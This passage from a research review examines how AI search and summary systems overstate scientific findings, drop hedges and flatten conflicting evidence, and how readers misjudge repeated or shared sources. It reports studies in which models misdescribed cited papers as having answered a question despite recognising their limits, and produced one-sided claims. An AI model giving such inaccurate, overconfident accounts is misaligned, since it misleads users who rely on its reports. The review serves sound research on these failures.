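The researchers also compared the models' summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Journalists or press officers might have drawn broad conclusions more often than these experts, who were writing for other specialists.

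The measure is strict enough to count a change from "did not result in" to "does not increase" as broader, although many readers would hardly notice it, and other research justifies some broad conclusions. The test is still fair, because a user who asks what a paper found has not asked the model to extend the finding.

The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but newer ones make a related mistake. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied a research question. The 40 questions came from newly accepted papers, which the systems could not look up. One was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol answered that this had been "substantially" studied, but the paper it cited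 had tested different privacy settings and used much more history per user.

The answers described a cited paper as nearly or fully answering the question 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers in a separate step, they rejected 31 of those 34 wrong descriptions. They could recognise a paper's limits but still left them out of the answer, like the models in the last section that could identify a shared origin but didn't use it.

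### When the documents disagree

Conflicting documents are common. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which searches for a quarter of open-domain questions returned contradictory evidence, even when the question was unambiguous. To see how models handle such evidence, they gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested topics and asked for three-paragraph reports. They then split each report into single claims and compared every claim with every page.

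About half of the claims had at least one page supporting them and at least one opposing them. A qualified claim could stay out of this group. If a report said that most people should get a vaccine but that some with severe allergies should not, a page about either group of people would count as support. An ordinary accuracy check would miss the opposing pages, because it passes a claim once any page supports it.

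Changing the instructions made little difference to the share of one-sided claims. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the share was 51% when the instructions didn't mention conflict, and 50% with either brief advice to hedge or detailed rules to name sources and note disagreements. For Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised it from 54% to 56%. Liu and colleagues caution that a report that gives one source's view in one sentence and the opposing view in the next can count as two one-sided claims, even if the report is balanced. The method therefore probably exaggerates how often reports hide a conflict, and may understate the benefit of the rules.

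In search products, the list of cited sources can look more balanced than the text. Huang and colleagues split the answers to 1,100 queries per system into single statements. They then used software to estimate how likely passages from each cited page were to support those statements. The average was 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini with search and 0.45 for AI Overviews. AI Overviews cited more pages but used each less thoroughly, and drew on them slightly less evenly.

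Some kinds of page contributed much less than others to AI Overviews. Social media and forum pages scored 22 points below the average of the pages cited with them, pages under 200 words scored 18 points below, and pages with a negative tone scored 14 points below. Wikipedia scored five points above. Both systems also made more use of pages with words such as "because" and "definitely". So if the article that found no benefit from the supplement was short and cautious, it might appear among the links and contribute almost nothing to the answer. The scores don't show whether a neglected page disagreed or was irrelevant, because both kinds would score low.

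When models combine conflicting studies in this way, they can arrive at what *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) calls "spurious consensus".

### Medical conclusions against expert reviews

Cochrane reviews are a better standard than a count of pages. In each review, experts gather the studies on one medical question, judge their quality and state how certain the combined result is. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, turned such reviews into questions and compared AI answers with the experts' conclusions. They put 268 of the questions to three public AI services.

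| Service | Share of the experts' facts covered | Answers with at least one contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | 37% | 56% |
| Google AI Mode | 38% | 59% |
| OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians | 54% | 51% |

An answer goes in the last column if even one of its many statements contradicts the review. For most of the models that the researchers tested separately, only about 4% to 8% of individual statements did. Omissions were more common than contradictions, and they matter here because the experts' conclusions include how certain the evidence is.

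Because the three services could have found the Cochrane reviews online, Jung infers in *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* that they probably failed in weighing, combining or communicating the evidence. That is plausible, but the services may not have retrieved the reviews. The researchers had better evidence for the agents whose steps they could follow. In 18 of the 20 logs they examined, the agent made a mistake in combining evidence, such as overstating the certainty of a result that the evidence left "very uncertain". In six, the agent made mistakes in finding or choosing sources.

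Newer models do better, but still poorly. In September 2026 the researchers tested seven recent models while blocking access to the Cochrane reviews. GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest combined score for correctness and coverage, 0.41 out of 1, compared with 0.34 for the best system in the original test. The experts' own conclusions scored 0.95 when the researchers submitted them as answers. Part of the gap exists because the scoring gives no credit for true statements that the review doesn't mention.

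### Possible causes

Length limits may be one reason summaries drop hedges and second opinions, since both take up words. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) provides some direct evidence. Shortening the transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove the hesitations of ordinary speech, while formal hedges stayed about as common or became slightly more so. A speaker who was audibly guessing could therefore come across as a careful expert in the shortened transcript.

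But length can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4o-mini used a smaller share of tentative words when it searched, even though those answers were longer. Rewrites of the medical documents for patients preserved fewer levels of certainty than summaries for clinicians, so simplification probably matters too. A cleaner test would compare summaries of several lengths, written by one model from the same documents, and none of the larger studies above did that.

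Training may also play a part. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters favour confident, widely applicable answers, and that models learn to produce them. They cite studies in which such training made models overconfident or less likely to hedge. Their own experiment did not compare a model before and after this training, so it can't show that the training caused the broad summaries. They did test temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. Lowering it to zero reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

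A developer's standing instruction to answer directly might have a similar effect, but none of these experiments added or removed one. Zyskind tested a similar instruction by asking models to begin with their judgment. When every system had the same papers, the share of answers that plainly said an unstudied question was unstudied rose only from 52% to 63%, because later sentences still exaggerated what earlier papers had done. A template that combined the model's judgment with its checks of the papers, each produced separately, raised the share to 92%, so the models had most of the right information but failed to convey it when they wrote the answer themselves.

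The results for medical documents were similar. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified a phrase's level of certainty 78% of the time, but it preserved that level in fewer than half of its uninstructed summaries.

### How readers respond to confident wording

Missing hedges matter only if readers draw conclusions from the wording. Huang and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely too heavily on AI answers that express no uncertainty, though they did not study readers in their own work. Confident sentences are also often easier to read, and ease of reading can by itself make a claim seem truer.

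*Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested the wording of scientific findings on 432 people. Each person rated 18 findings on five-point scales. Six were generics such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", six were in the past tense, and six contained "might" or "the study suggests". Different people saw the same finding in different forms, so the researchers could separate the effect of the wording from that of the content.

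Hedged findings scored 0.14 points lower for credibility than generics, and past-tense findings scored 0.05 points higher than generics. Wording had a larger effect on ratings of how widely a finding applied, with generics scoring 0.36 points above past-tense findings and 0.30 above hedged ones. These averages combine human ratings with 100 sets of chatbot ratings. Laypeople took generics to apply more widely than psychologists and biomedical researchers did.

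Readers in this experiment took confident wording as a weak sign that a finding was accurate and a stronger sign that it was general. The past-tense result suggests that a careful summary need not sound less believable. For example, "The supplement helped adults over 60 in a four-week trial" keeps the limits of the finding that "the supplement improves sleep" leaves out.

People also distinguished between hedges. When asked how best to report a typical positive result, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic. Many disliked "might", and one participant said it "doesn't need any study at all to say that". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. If people's ratings did teach models to prefer bare claims, those ratings must differ from the preferences people state when comparing the wordings side by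 side.

### When leaving out dissent is right

A summary that reported every objection would also mislead. In the earlier example of four favourable trials and a fifth that found no benefit, the probability that the supplement works was 0.92 without the fifth trial. Including it lowered the probability to 0.91 if the trial was poor and 0.57 if it was large and careful. Omitting the poor trial would therefore barely change a reader's estimate, but omitting the careful one would be a serious error. A phrase such as "studies disagree" fits both cases, and could make a reader far too doubtful when the fifth trial is poor.

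The right treatment also depends on why the documents conflict. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) uses the example of a question about Michael Jordan, a name that several people share. A model should give an answer for each of them but filter out a page that is wrong about one. When someone asks about bixonimania, it is more useful to tell them it was a hoax than to give a balanced account of whether it exists.

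Pointing out conflicts to a model does seem to help more often than it hurts. Liu and colleagues had models answer questions about common misconceptions, then answer again after being told where their documents conflicted. Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. In one case, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages contradicted it. The method treats all pages as equally reliable, and asking one model to first judge their trustworthiness improved its accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

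Models can also add unwarranted doubt. In Zyskind's test, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the new research questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. In the rest, it usually acknowledged that the question was open but described related papers as having done most of the work needed to answer it. Across 22 models, the more capable ones tended to judge more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. When a paper had answered the question, the systems said so plainly in 88% to 100% of cases. Adding hedges therefore does not fix overconfidence, because it can hide a correct conclusion.

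A model needs information about the evidence behind the other sources to determine whether a dissenting source is weak enough to leave out. In the one-study case, only one of the five articles found no benefit, but the other four are all based on the same trial, so the dissenting article reports one of only two trials.

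## How people judge agreement among sources they can see

People usually become more confident in an answer when several others give the same one. In this shortcut, called the *consensus heuristic*, people treat the number of agreeing sources as a sign of the truth. According to Oktar and Lombrozo, by the age of three children draw stronger conclusions from several informants than from one. Nearly all adults use this heuristic too. In *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, Alister, Ransom and colleagues (2024) showed people sets of four social media posts about a claim. For 96% of participants, four posts that agreed were more persuasive than four that split evenly. The median difference was 23 points on a 100-point scale.

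Treating agreement as a sign of accuracy often works. Suppose three people separately answer a question with five options, and each has a 60% chance of picking the right option and a 10% chance of picking each wrong one. All three will pick the right option in 21.6% of cases and the same wrong option in 0.4%. When all three agree, they are therefore right about 98% of the time, because people who err independently seldom make the same mistake.

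Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, simulated groups of many sizes and mixtures of ability. As long as the members were independent and unbiased, closer agreement meant more accurate answers in every mixture. In six experiments with 1,197 people in the UK, participants also inferred accuracy from agreement when they knew nothing about the informants' ability. They did so less strongly when the informants had a systematic bias, so people have some sense that bias can produce agreement too.

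Another common but bad reason for sources to agree is that they all rely on the same source. A 2018 study by Harvey and colleagues looked at 45 blogs that deny climate science and found that about 80% relied on one blogger, who had done no original research on polar bears.

### Four experts or one

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether readers notice when sources are not independent. They gave 240 US adults invented news articles about Japan's economy. Each article named one expert, in blue underlined text that looked like a link.

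- In the true-consensus group, 80 people read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and one that predicted the opposite.
- In the false-consensus group, another 80 read the same five articles, but all four favourable ones cited the same expert.
- In the no-consensus group, the last 80 read just one article on each side.

Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve. Readers who counted experts would give the same rating after false consensus as after no consensus, since both have one expert on each side, while readers who counted articles would give the same rating after false consensus as after true consensus.

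The participants came close to counting articles. True consensus raised the average rating by 15 points over no consensus, and false consensus raised it by 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The finding that people often give false consensus as much weight as true consensus is called the *illusion of consensus*. Inattention doesn't explain it, because the pattern was the same among participants who later picked out the experts' names from a list of ten without a mistake.

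Yousif and colleagues ran four more experiments, each with 240 new people. The table shows how many points each kind of consensus added to the average rating, compared with no consensus.

| Experiment | True consensus | False consensus |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about an economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays about a tax policy | 12 | 11 |
| News articles, sources recalled before rating | 14 | 11 |
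| News articles, only people who had called true consensus more believable | 20 | 14 |
| News articles about a bear sighting | 23 | 4 |

The student essays addressed two possible justifications for the first result. Readers had little reason to think the students had checked an economist's claim, because students lack the expertise to do it. The favourable essays all contained the same six facts, so the extra essays added no new arguments.

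In the third experiment, participants had to identify the experts before giving their ratings, which may have helped a little. When the researchers left out the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings, those in the false-consensus condition were between those in the other two conditions. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the experiment.

The fourth experiment first asked people which they would find more believable, articles that cited different sources or articles that cited the same one. Half chose different sources, 16% chose the same source, and 33% said it made no difference. Those who chose different sources later gave false consensus 14 points and true consensus 20. That gap was not statistically significant either, but each group contained only about 40 of them, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. True consensus also scored slightly higher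 in the previous three experiments. Together, the results look more like weak sensitivity to shared sources than no sensitivity.

In the fifth experiment, the articles quoted students who said that a bear was, or was not, on their school's campus. This time, readers mostly discounted the repetition. Four articles quoting the same student added only four points. People don't always count articles. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for questions whose answers are hard to know.

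### Whether readers doubted that the experts were independent

The 13-point gain for false consensus looks too high, since one expert on each side should roughly cancel out. Nobody knows how reliable the invented experts were, so it is harder to say whether the 15-point gain for true consensus was too low. If the ratings are probabilities and readers start at 50%, a 15-point gain is about right for independent experts who are each correct 55% of the time, but the gain should have been about 36 points if each is correct 65% of the time.

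Readers may also have doubted that the experts were independent. Economists often use the same official statistics and similar models, so agreement among four of them may provide much less evidence than agreement among four independent experts. Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* describes experiments from 2022 in which Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes tested this explanation. They first repeated the study of a tax policy and found the illusion again. They then told some of the true-consensus readers that the experts had used different data and methods, and for these readers true consensus was more convincing than false consensus.

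The team also ran a version about election polls, in which 200 people read invented tweets about a vote in a fictional country. The tweets made clear that the pollsters had gathered their data separately, and again people found several polls more convincing than one poll that several news outlets repeated. The result held in another study of 365 people, some of whom saw tweets from individuals instead of news outlets.

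Doubts about independence can explain why true consensus added so little confidence in the original experiments, but not why false consensus added any. Even in the poll experiments, people did not discount false consensus completely. Connor Desai offers two possible reasons. One is that repetition makes a claim familiar, and Weaver and colleagues found in 2007 that even one person who repeats an opinion can make it seem widespread. The other is that readers may infer that an expert whom everybody cites is the best one available.

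### Differences between readers

A small average effect can hide large differences between people, so Alister and colleagues looked for these differences by asking 75 participants to each judge 60 claims, such as "Narcissists are more politically engaged". Participants rated a claim, read four posts about it, and rated it again. Each post came from a different user, who shared a report from a university or news organisation and explained why it was persuasive. For 20 claims, the four users agreed and shared four different reports. For another 20, they agreed but all shared the same report. For the last 20, they disagreed.

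On average, different reports moved people only two points further than a single report did. But 22% of participants clearly preferred different reports, with a median difference of nine points, and 8% preferred the single report by just as much. The other 70% showed no clear preference, although the study could have missed a slight one with 20 claims of each kind. People who leaned one way in the first session tended to lean the same way on another day.

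The full study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), describes the same pattern in 78 US adults. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025) that 23% of participants consistently preferred independent sources.

Alister and colleagues found a result that does not fit the bear experiment. They included claims that an eyewitness could settle, such as whether a mayor had saved a child from a burning building, as well as economic forecasts and matters of taste. Agreement was more persuasive when a claim had a knowable answer, but the difference between one report and four was no larger for those claims. This may be because the single source was an organisation that had investigated the claim. A news organisation can interview many witnesses, whereas the student in the bear articles was only one witness.

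### What happens after more repetition

Most of these experiments repeated a source only four times. Connor Desai and colleagues went up to ten, using invented posts about genetically modified crops. Participants began with one post in favour and one against, then saw three sets of three more posts, all in favour, and gave a rating after each stage. For one group, every favourable post cited the same expert through a different news outlet, while for the other, each cited a new expert.

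After the first three extra posts, confidence had risen about equally in both groups. It then levelled off among people who saw posts from the same expert but kept rising among those who saw posts from different experts. The first experiment included 132 people, and the pattern was the same in a second experiment with 146 people, where most posts opposed the crops.

So people can distinguish the two kinds of consensus once the repetition becomes obvious. But the repeated expert still benefited from the first few repeats, and that benefit levelled off without disappearing. The researchers also excluded people who misremembered how many experts they had seen, so the results apply to readers who had noticed the repetition. Both experiments used a single topic on which most people have no firm opinion.

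### A task with a correct answer

Unlike the experiments with articles and posts, the task in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) has an exact right answer to compare people's answers with. *Correlation neglect* is the tendency to treat related pieces of information as if they were independent, which leads to double counting.

Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for closer estimates. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate that was right on average. In one round, the container held 10 items and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four numbers and could average them to get 7.75.

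A second group saw A's estimate of 12 and three reports, each of which averaged A's estimate with one of the others:

- (12 + 9) / 2 = 10.5
- (12 + 10) / 2 = 11
- (12 + 0) / 2 = 6

This group had the same information. A participant could recover B's estimate, for example, by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12. The best answer was therefore still 7.75. Someone who took the four numbers at face value would average 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, and get 9.88.

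The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The second group's answers were off in the predicted direction in nine of ten rounds, even though everyone knew how the reports worked. Participants had to calculate some of these averages correctly before they could begin.

Averaging the four reports gives computer A five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The result is only as precise as the average of about 2.3 independent estimates, although the person has information from four. It can still be the better estimate in a single round. Here 9.88 is closer to the true number than 7.75, because A was closer than the average of all four. Over many rounds, though, people who neglect the correlation follow A's errors too closely, whether A is too high or too low. At the standard rate of pay, the second group earned about €2.70 less per person than the first.

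Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale from 0 (the correct answer) to 1 (taking every report at face value). The table gives the median score in several versions of the task.

| Version | Median neglect |
|---|---|
| Four separate estimates | 0.05 |
| A's estimate and three averages | 0.68 |
| The same, with three times the pay | 0.65 |
| Two computers, one average | 0.00 |
| Two computers, more reports based on the same two estimates | 0.25 |

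The size of the effect is less certain than the main result suggests. Enke and Zimmermann also ran two slightly altered versions with three averages, and the medians were 0.24 and 0.39. The medians also don't describe most participants, who were close to either 0 or 1 because they either saw the problem and solved it or missed it entirely.

Higher pay made participants spend longer on the task without making them more accurate, which suggests that laziness didn't cause the neglect. The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle either, since most people could do the sums once they realised that they needed to. The last two rows of the table require the same calculation, but the version with more reports produced more neglect. The simplest version was very easy because its one average was already the right answer. When the instructions explained separate and averaged reports side by side, and warned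 participants to watch which kind they were getting, average neglect fell by 0.25.

### Whether citing a source endorses it

A reader might defend placing more confidence in an expert whom several sources quote. If four journalists all chose to quote the same economist, they may have compared experts and found her to be the best. Yousif and colleagues raise this possibility, which resembles Coady's argument that an informed follower's choice of expert is evidence. Connor Desai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some participants reasoned this way, writing that an expert seemed especially credible because so many posts mentioned her.

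A majority can even become more accurate when its weaker members copy a good source. In the earlier example of one strong source and two weaker ones, the majority was right only 79% of the time. If the two weaker sources copied the strong one, the majority would be right 90% of the time, as often as the strong source alone. Oktar and Lombrozo describe this kind of benefit when a novice hears an expert's judgement before giving an opinion. However, if the weaker sources only copied the strong one, agreement among all three would add no evidence beyond the strong source's judgement.

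How much confidence repeated citation deserves depends on whether the people citing a source selected or checked it. Suppose again that four articles favour the supplement and a fifth reports one unfavourable trial. The table gives the probability that the supplement works, given an even prior and each of the three kinds of journalist from the earlier examples. Those who select prefer well-designed trials, and those who check drop half of all false results. All the journalists work independently.

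| What each journalist does | Four articles on one trial | Four articles on four trials |
|---|---|---|
| Copies whatever arrives | 0.50 | 0.865 |
| Selects good trials | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Checks the result | 0.89 | 0.98 |

If journalists only choose their experts with care, four articles on one trial justify an 11-point rise from 0.50, about a quarter of the 43 points that four trials would justify. If every journalist independently catches half of all false results, the rises are 39 and 48 points. Participants in the first experiment gave false consensus 13 points and true consensus 15. That ratio is reasonable for someone who believes journalists check results this way, but not for someone who believes they only choose their experts carefully.

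The other experiments make it unlikely that most participants had such a belief. The students who wrote the essays could not have checked an economic forecast, yet false consensus was almost as persuasive as true consensus. A student might have picked the most convincing source, but that would justify far less confidence than checking the forecast would. When Yousif and colleagues asked people directly, only 16% said that several articles with one source were more believable than articles with different sources.

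In Enke and Zimmermann's task, the intermediaries could not endorse a source. They were computers that averaged numbers by a fixed rule, so participants had no reason to think they had chosen computer A for its quality. Many participants still counted A's estimate several times. The endorsement defence probably holds for some readers of real journalism, but people also double count when no endorsement is possible.

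### When real agreement has too little effect

People can also give agreement too little weight, especially on subjects where they already have firm views. Oktar and Lombrozo describe a study of 96 controversies in science, morality, politics and religion that told participants how many people disagreed with them. The true figure was on average about 25% higher than they had assumed, but about 85% reported no new doubts and about 75% did not change their beliefs. Some of this stubbornness is reasonable, because the number of people who hold a moral view is poor evidence that the view is right.

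The same excuse is weaker when the people who agree are scientists. Messages that tell the public about a scientific consensus shift beliefs by only 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations on average, or two to six points on a 100-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 20. That is much smaller than the 23-point effect in Alister and colleagues' study, although the two figures come from different comparisons.

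The experiments that find that people trust repetition too much mostly ask about things few people have considered before, such as a Swedish tax or the contents of an imaginary container. Someone searching for an unfamiliar supplement is in a similar position. But someone who has taken the supplement for ten years and is sure it works may be more likely to dismiss four good trials than to overrate one.

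### When readers can't see who cited whom

Participants in all of these experiments had information about where the claims came from. Yousif and colleagues made the experts' names look like links, Alister and colleagues showed the report each user was sharing, and Enke and Zimmermann explained exactly how each number was produced. Connor Desai and colleagues reduced the illusion of consensus by making the claims' origins even clearer.

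An AI summary may hide the fact that four articles rely on the same trial. If it says "Research shows that the supplement improves sleep," even a reader who would have discounted the shared evidence can't tell that it is shared. But the summary also replaces the four articles with one sentence, so the reader doesn't experience the repetition that misled people in the experiments. Any impression that many researchers agree has to come from the wording or the links, and we can't predict how strong it will be from the size of the illusion among people who read whole articles.

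## How repetition and easy reading raise belief

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. Someone who reads in an AI summary that the supplement improves sleep may read it again in the headlines below, in a search the next week and in another assistant's answer. The claim may then seem more believable, even if every version comes from one trial.

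### The standard experiment

The research goes back to *Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977), in which people rated the truth of 60 plausible statements, some true and some false. Few college students would have known which were true. *That's just like, your opinion, man* (2023) quotes one of the false statements: "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". The ratings took place in three sessions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up in every session, and people grew more confident in these, whether they were true or false. Ratings of the statements that appeared only once did not change over the sessions.

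Most later experiments have two phases. In the exposure phase, participants read a set of statements, often while rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a mixture of these old statements and new ones. Researchers usually repeat different statements for different participants, so a difference in average ratings between old and new statements must come from repetition rather than content.

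Dechêne and colleagues (2010) combined 51 studies and found that repetition raised belief by 0.39 standard deviations when they compared people's first and second ratings of the same statement, and by about 0.5 when they compared old statements with new ones. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After they corrected for suspiciously large effects in small studies, the average was 0.37 standard deviations, or about seven points on a 100-point scale where ratings have a standard deviation of 20.

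The studies behind the average found very different effects. The table gives the effect, in standard deviations, for some of the groups that Ye and colleagues compared.

| What varied | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task at the first encounter | Judging whether the statement is true | 0.10 |
| | Something unrelated, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| | Only reading or listening | 0.47 |
| Sign of truth or falsehood at the first encounter | Sign that it is false | −0.18 |
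| | None | 0.43 |
| | Sign that it is true | 0.70 |
| Kind of statement | News headlines | 0.17 |
| | Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 |

The studies in these groups also differ in other ways, but the gap between judging truth and the other two tasks remained when the researchers accounted for those differences. People who ask themselves whether a claim is true when they first see it believe it only slightly more after seeing it again, at least for a day or two. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference.

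In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues checked what each participant knew and found that repetition raised belief "even when participants knew better". Participants sometimes relied on how easily they took in a statement, even though they had the relevant knowledge. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (2024) reports that prior conviction doesn't remove the effect either. However, Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements.

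The first repetition raises belief the most. Fazio, Pillai and Patel found in 2022 that belief kept rising over as many as 16 repetitions, but by less and less. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr found that the effect also shrinks with time. They tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and people believed repeated statements more than new ones at all four points.

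### Why a second encounter helps

The leading explanation is *processing fluency*, which is how easy a statement feels to read and understand. A statement takes less effort to process the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign that the statement is true. In *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, Pillai and Fazio (2024) distinguish perceptual fluency, the ease of seeing or hearing the words, from conceptual fluency, the ease of grasping what they mean.

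A second explanation is that familiar statements give people a vague sense of having heard them before, which they may count as support. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010) argue in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling* that retrieving a statement from memory can itself increase belief in it.

According to a third account, the referential theory, people judge a statement by how coherently the things it mentions are linked in memory. Reading that the supplement improves sleep links the supplement's name to sleep, and reading it again strengthens the link. The statement then fits better with what the person remembers, although some of that memory comes from the earlier reading.

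These explanations are hard to separate because they mostly predict the same results, and more than one may be right. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* (2026) used response times to break the judgement into stages. People read repeated items faster, leaned towards answering "true", and accumulated evidence for that answer more quickly. Ye and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the effect reversed after participants had learned to associate ease with falsehood. This suggests that people interpret ease based on experience, and that ease does not automatically produce belief.

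### Print that is easier to read

If ease itself raises belief, anything that makes a statement easier to read should make it more credible, even without repetition. Reber and Schwarz tested this in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999). They showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easier or harder to read against the background. People judged the more legible statements to be true more often.

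This result has been tested in far fewer studies than the 182 on repetition. Other researchers have reported effects of colour contrast, but there is no large preregistered replication. In two experiments for a doctoral thesis, Henderson tried to reproduce a related finding, that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, but found no effect large enough to matter. Pillai and Fazio cite evidence that judgements of truth depend more on how easily people grasp the meaning than on how easily they see the words.

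An AI summary is usually short, grammatical and free of jargon, so it may well be easier to read than the pages behind it. Results about print colour are weak evidence that this ease makes readers believe the summary more. A study of prose would also have to separate ease of reading from the other things that make good writing persuasive, such as clearer reasons. The earlier comparison of wordings is another reason for caution, because participants judged findings in the past tense slightly more credible than short, bare generics.

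### One voice that sounds like several

Repetition can also change how widely held a view seems. *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) reports six experiments on this with university students.

In the first study, 177 students read comments from a supposed focus group of New Jersey homeowners about setting land aside as open space. One group read a single comment in favour, from a man called Jim. Another read three comments in favour, all from Jim. A third read the same three comments, but from Jim, Mark and John. Everyone then estimated what share of the state's homeowners agreed.

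The table shows the estimates from the four experiments in which participants gave a percentage. In the fourth, half of the students read about a real party and half about an invented one.

| Experiment | One comment | Three from one person | Three from three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space in New Jersey | 57% | 66% | 72% |
| Copied email, invented Belgian party | 38% | 44% | not tested |
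| Open space, with a test of reaction times | 60% | 67% | not tested |
| Abortion policy, invented Belgian party | 43% | 63% | not tested |
| Abortion policy, US Republican Party | 43% | 39% | not tested |

Jim's persistence could be real evidence, since he might press his point only when he senses that the room agrees. The copied email was meant to rule this out. A party member had written once to party officials, and two more copies of the message appeared at the bottom of the page as if the email software had malfunctioned. The copies still raised the estimate by six points. The effect also held among the 271 of 305 participants who correctly reported afterwards that there was one writer and that the texts were identical.

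Weaver and colleagues argue that the repeated opinion came to mind more easily. To test this, they had students decide as fast as possible whether strings of letters were words. Students who had read three comments from Jim recognised words such as "tree" and "nature" 64 milliseconds faster than neutral words, compared with 22 milliseconds for students who had read one. Faster students also gave higher estimates of support. But speed accounted for only a small part of the effect of repetition. The estimated effect fell from 0.17 to 0.14 when the researchers controlled for speed. Reaction times are an imperfect measure of familiarity, so the explanation could still be right, but this experiment alone does not establish it.

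The last two experiments tested the limits of the repetition effect. Repetition had no effect on estimates for the Republican Party, probably because students already knew where it stood on abortion. Princeton students likewise knew that most of their peers opposed setting up professional schools, but this knowledge protected them only briefly. Three comments in favour from one student made no reliable difference when they gave their estimates immediately. The same comments raised their estimate of support from 3.55 to 4.37 on a seven-point scale when they spent about five minutes on an unrelated science article before estimating.

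Weaver and colleagues report that one person's three statements had on average 90% of the influence of three people's. This figure seems to compare whole estimates, which makes repetition look stronger than it was. In the first experiment, estimates were 57% after a single comment, 66% after one person's repeated comments, and 72% after comments from three people. Repetition therefore produced about 90% of the three-person estimate, but the single comment alone produced 79% of it. Measured as a rise from the single comment, repetition added nine points of a possible 15, or about 60%. Other questions in the same experiment gave 40% to 50%, while in a smaller experiment, about who should run the music company Napster, one repetitive employee was as influential as three. So people distinguished one speaker from three in some of the experiments, but they gave one speaker's repetition far too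 much weight.

### New words and new speakers

On the web, claims are rarely repeated in the same words. In three preregistered experiments with 718 people, Pillai and Fazio tested whether rewording a claim or changing its speaker alters the effect of repetition on belief. Participants saw some news headlines three times, scattered among dozens of others. These headlines, such as one about cocaine in a shipment of bananas, were repeated either word for word or as other news outlets had phrased them. In the second and third experiments, each headline appeared beside a photograph of the person who had supposedly shared it. Participants later rated the headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true).

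| Experiment | New headlines | Repeated, same words or same person | Repeated, new words or new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording varied | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.81 |
| People varied | 3.66 | 3.81 | 3.79 |
| Both varied | 3.64 | 3.81 | 3.82 |

Repetition raised belief by 0.13 to 0.20 points, and neither new words nor new people raised it further. Pillai and Fazio designed the experiments to detect a difference of 0.1 points, so they are unlikely to have missed a large one. The results favour conceptual fluency as the explanation, since only the meaning stayed the same across different wordings.

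Perceived agreement followed the same pattern. Participants in the third experiment thought that 56% of social media users would believe a new headline and 60% would believe a repeated one, whether one person or three had shared it. This four-point rise is smaller than those Weaver and colleagues found, but it comes from a different laboratory and different material.

In the last section's experiments, people sometimes gave more weight to several experts than to one, but they saw posts on a single topic one after another. Here other stories came between the repetitions, and participants had trouble remembering who had said what. Their average estimate of how many people had shared a headline was 1.8 when the true number was one and 2.1 when it was three. Even those who remembered best did not believe headlines shared by three people more than headlines shared by one. This may be partly because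 participants did not see sharing as endorsement. Only 11.5% suggested that people had shared the headlines because they believed them.

If this result carries over to search, it affects whether readers notice that articles share an origin. A reader who compares five articles side by side might notice that four describe the same trial, but one who reads the same four over a month has to remember where each claim came from, and people seem to be poor at that.

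### Repetition that a model writes

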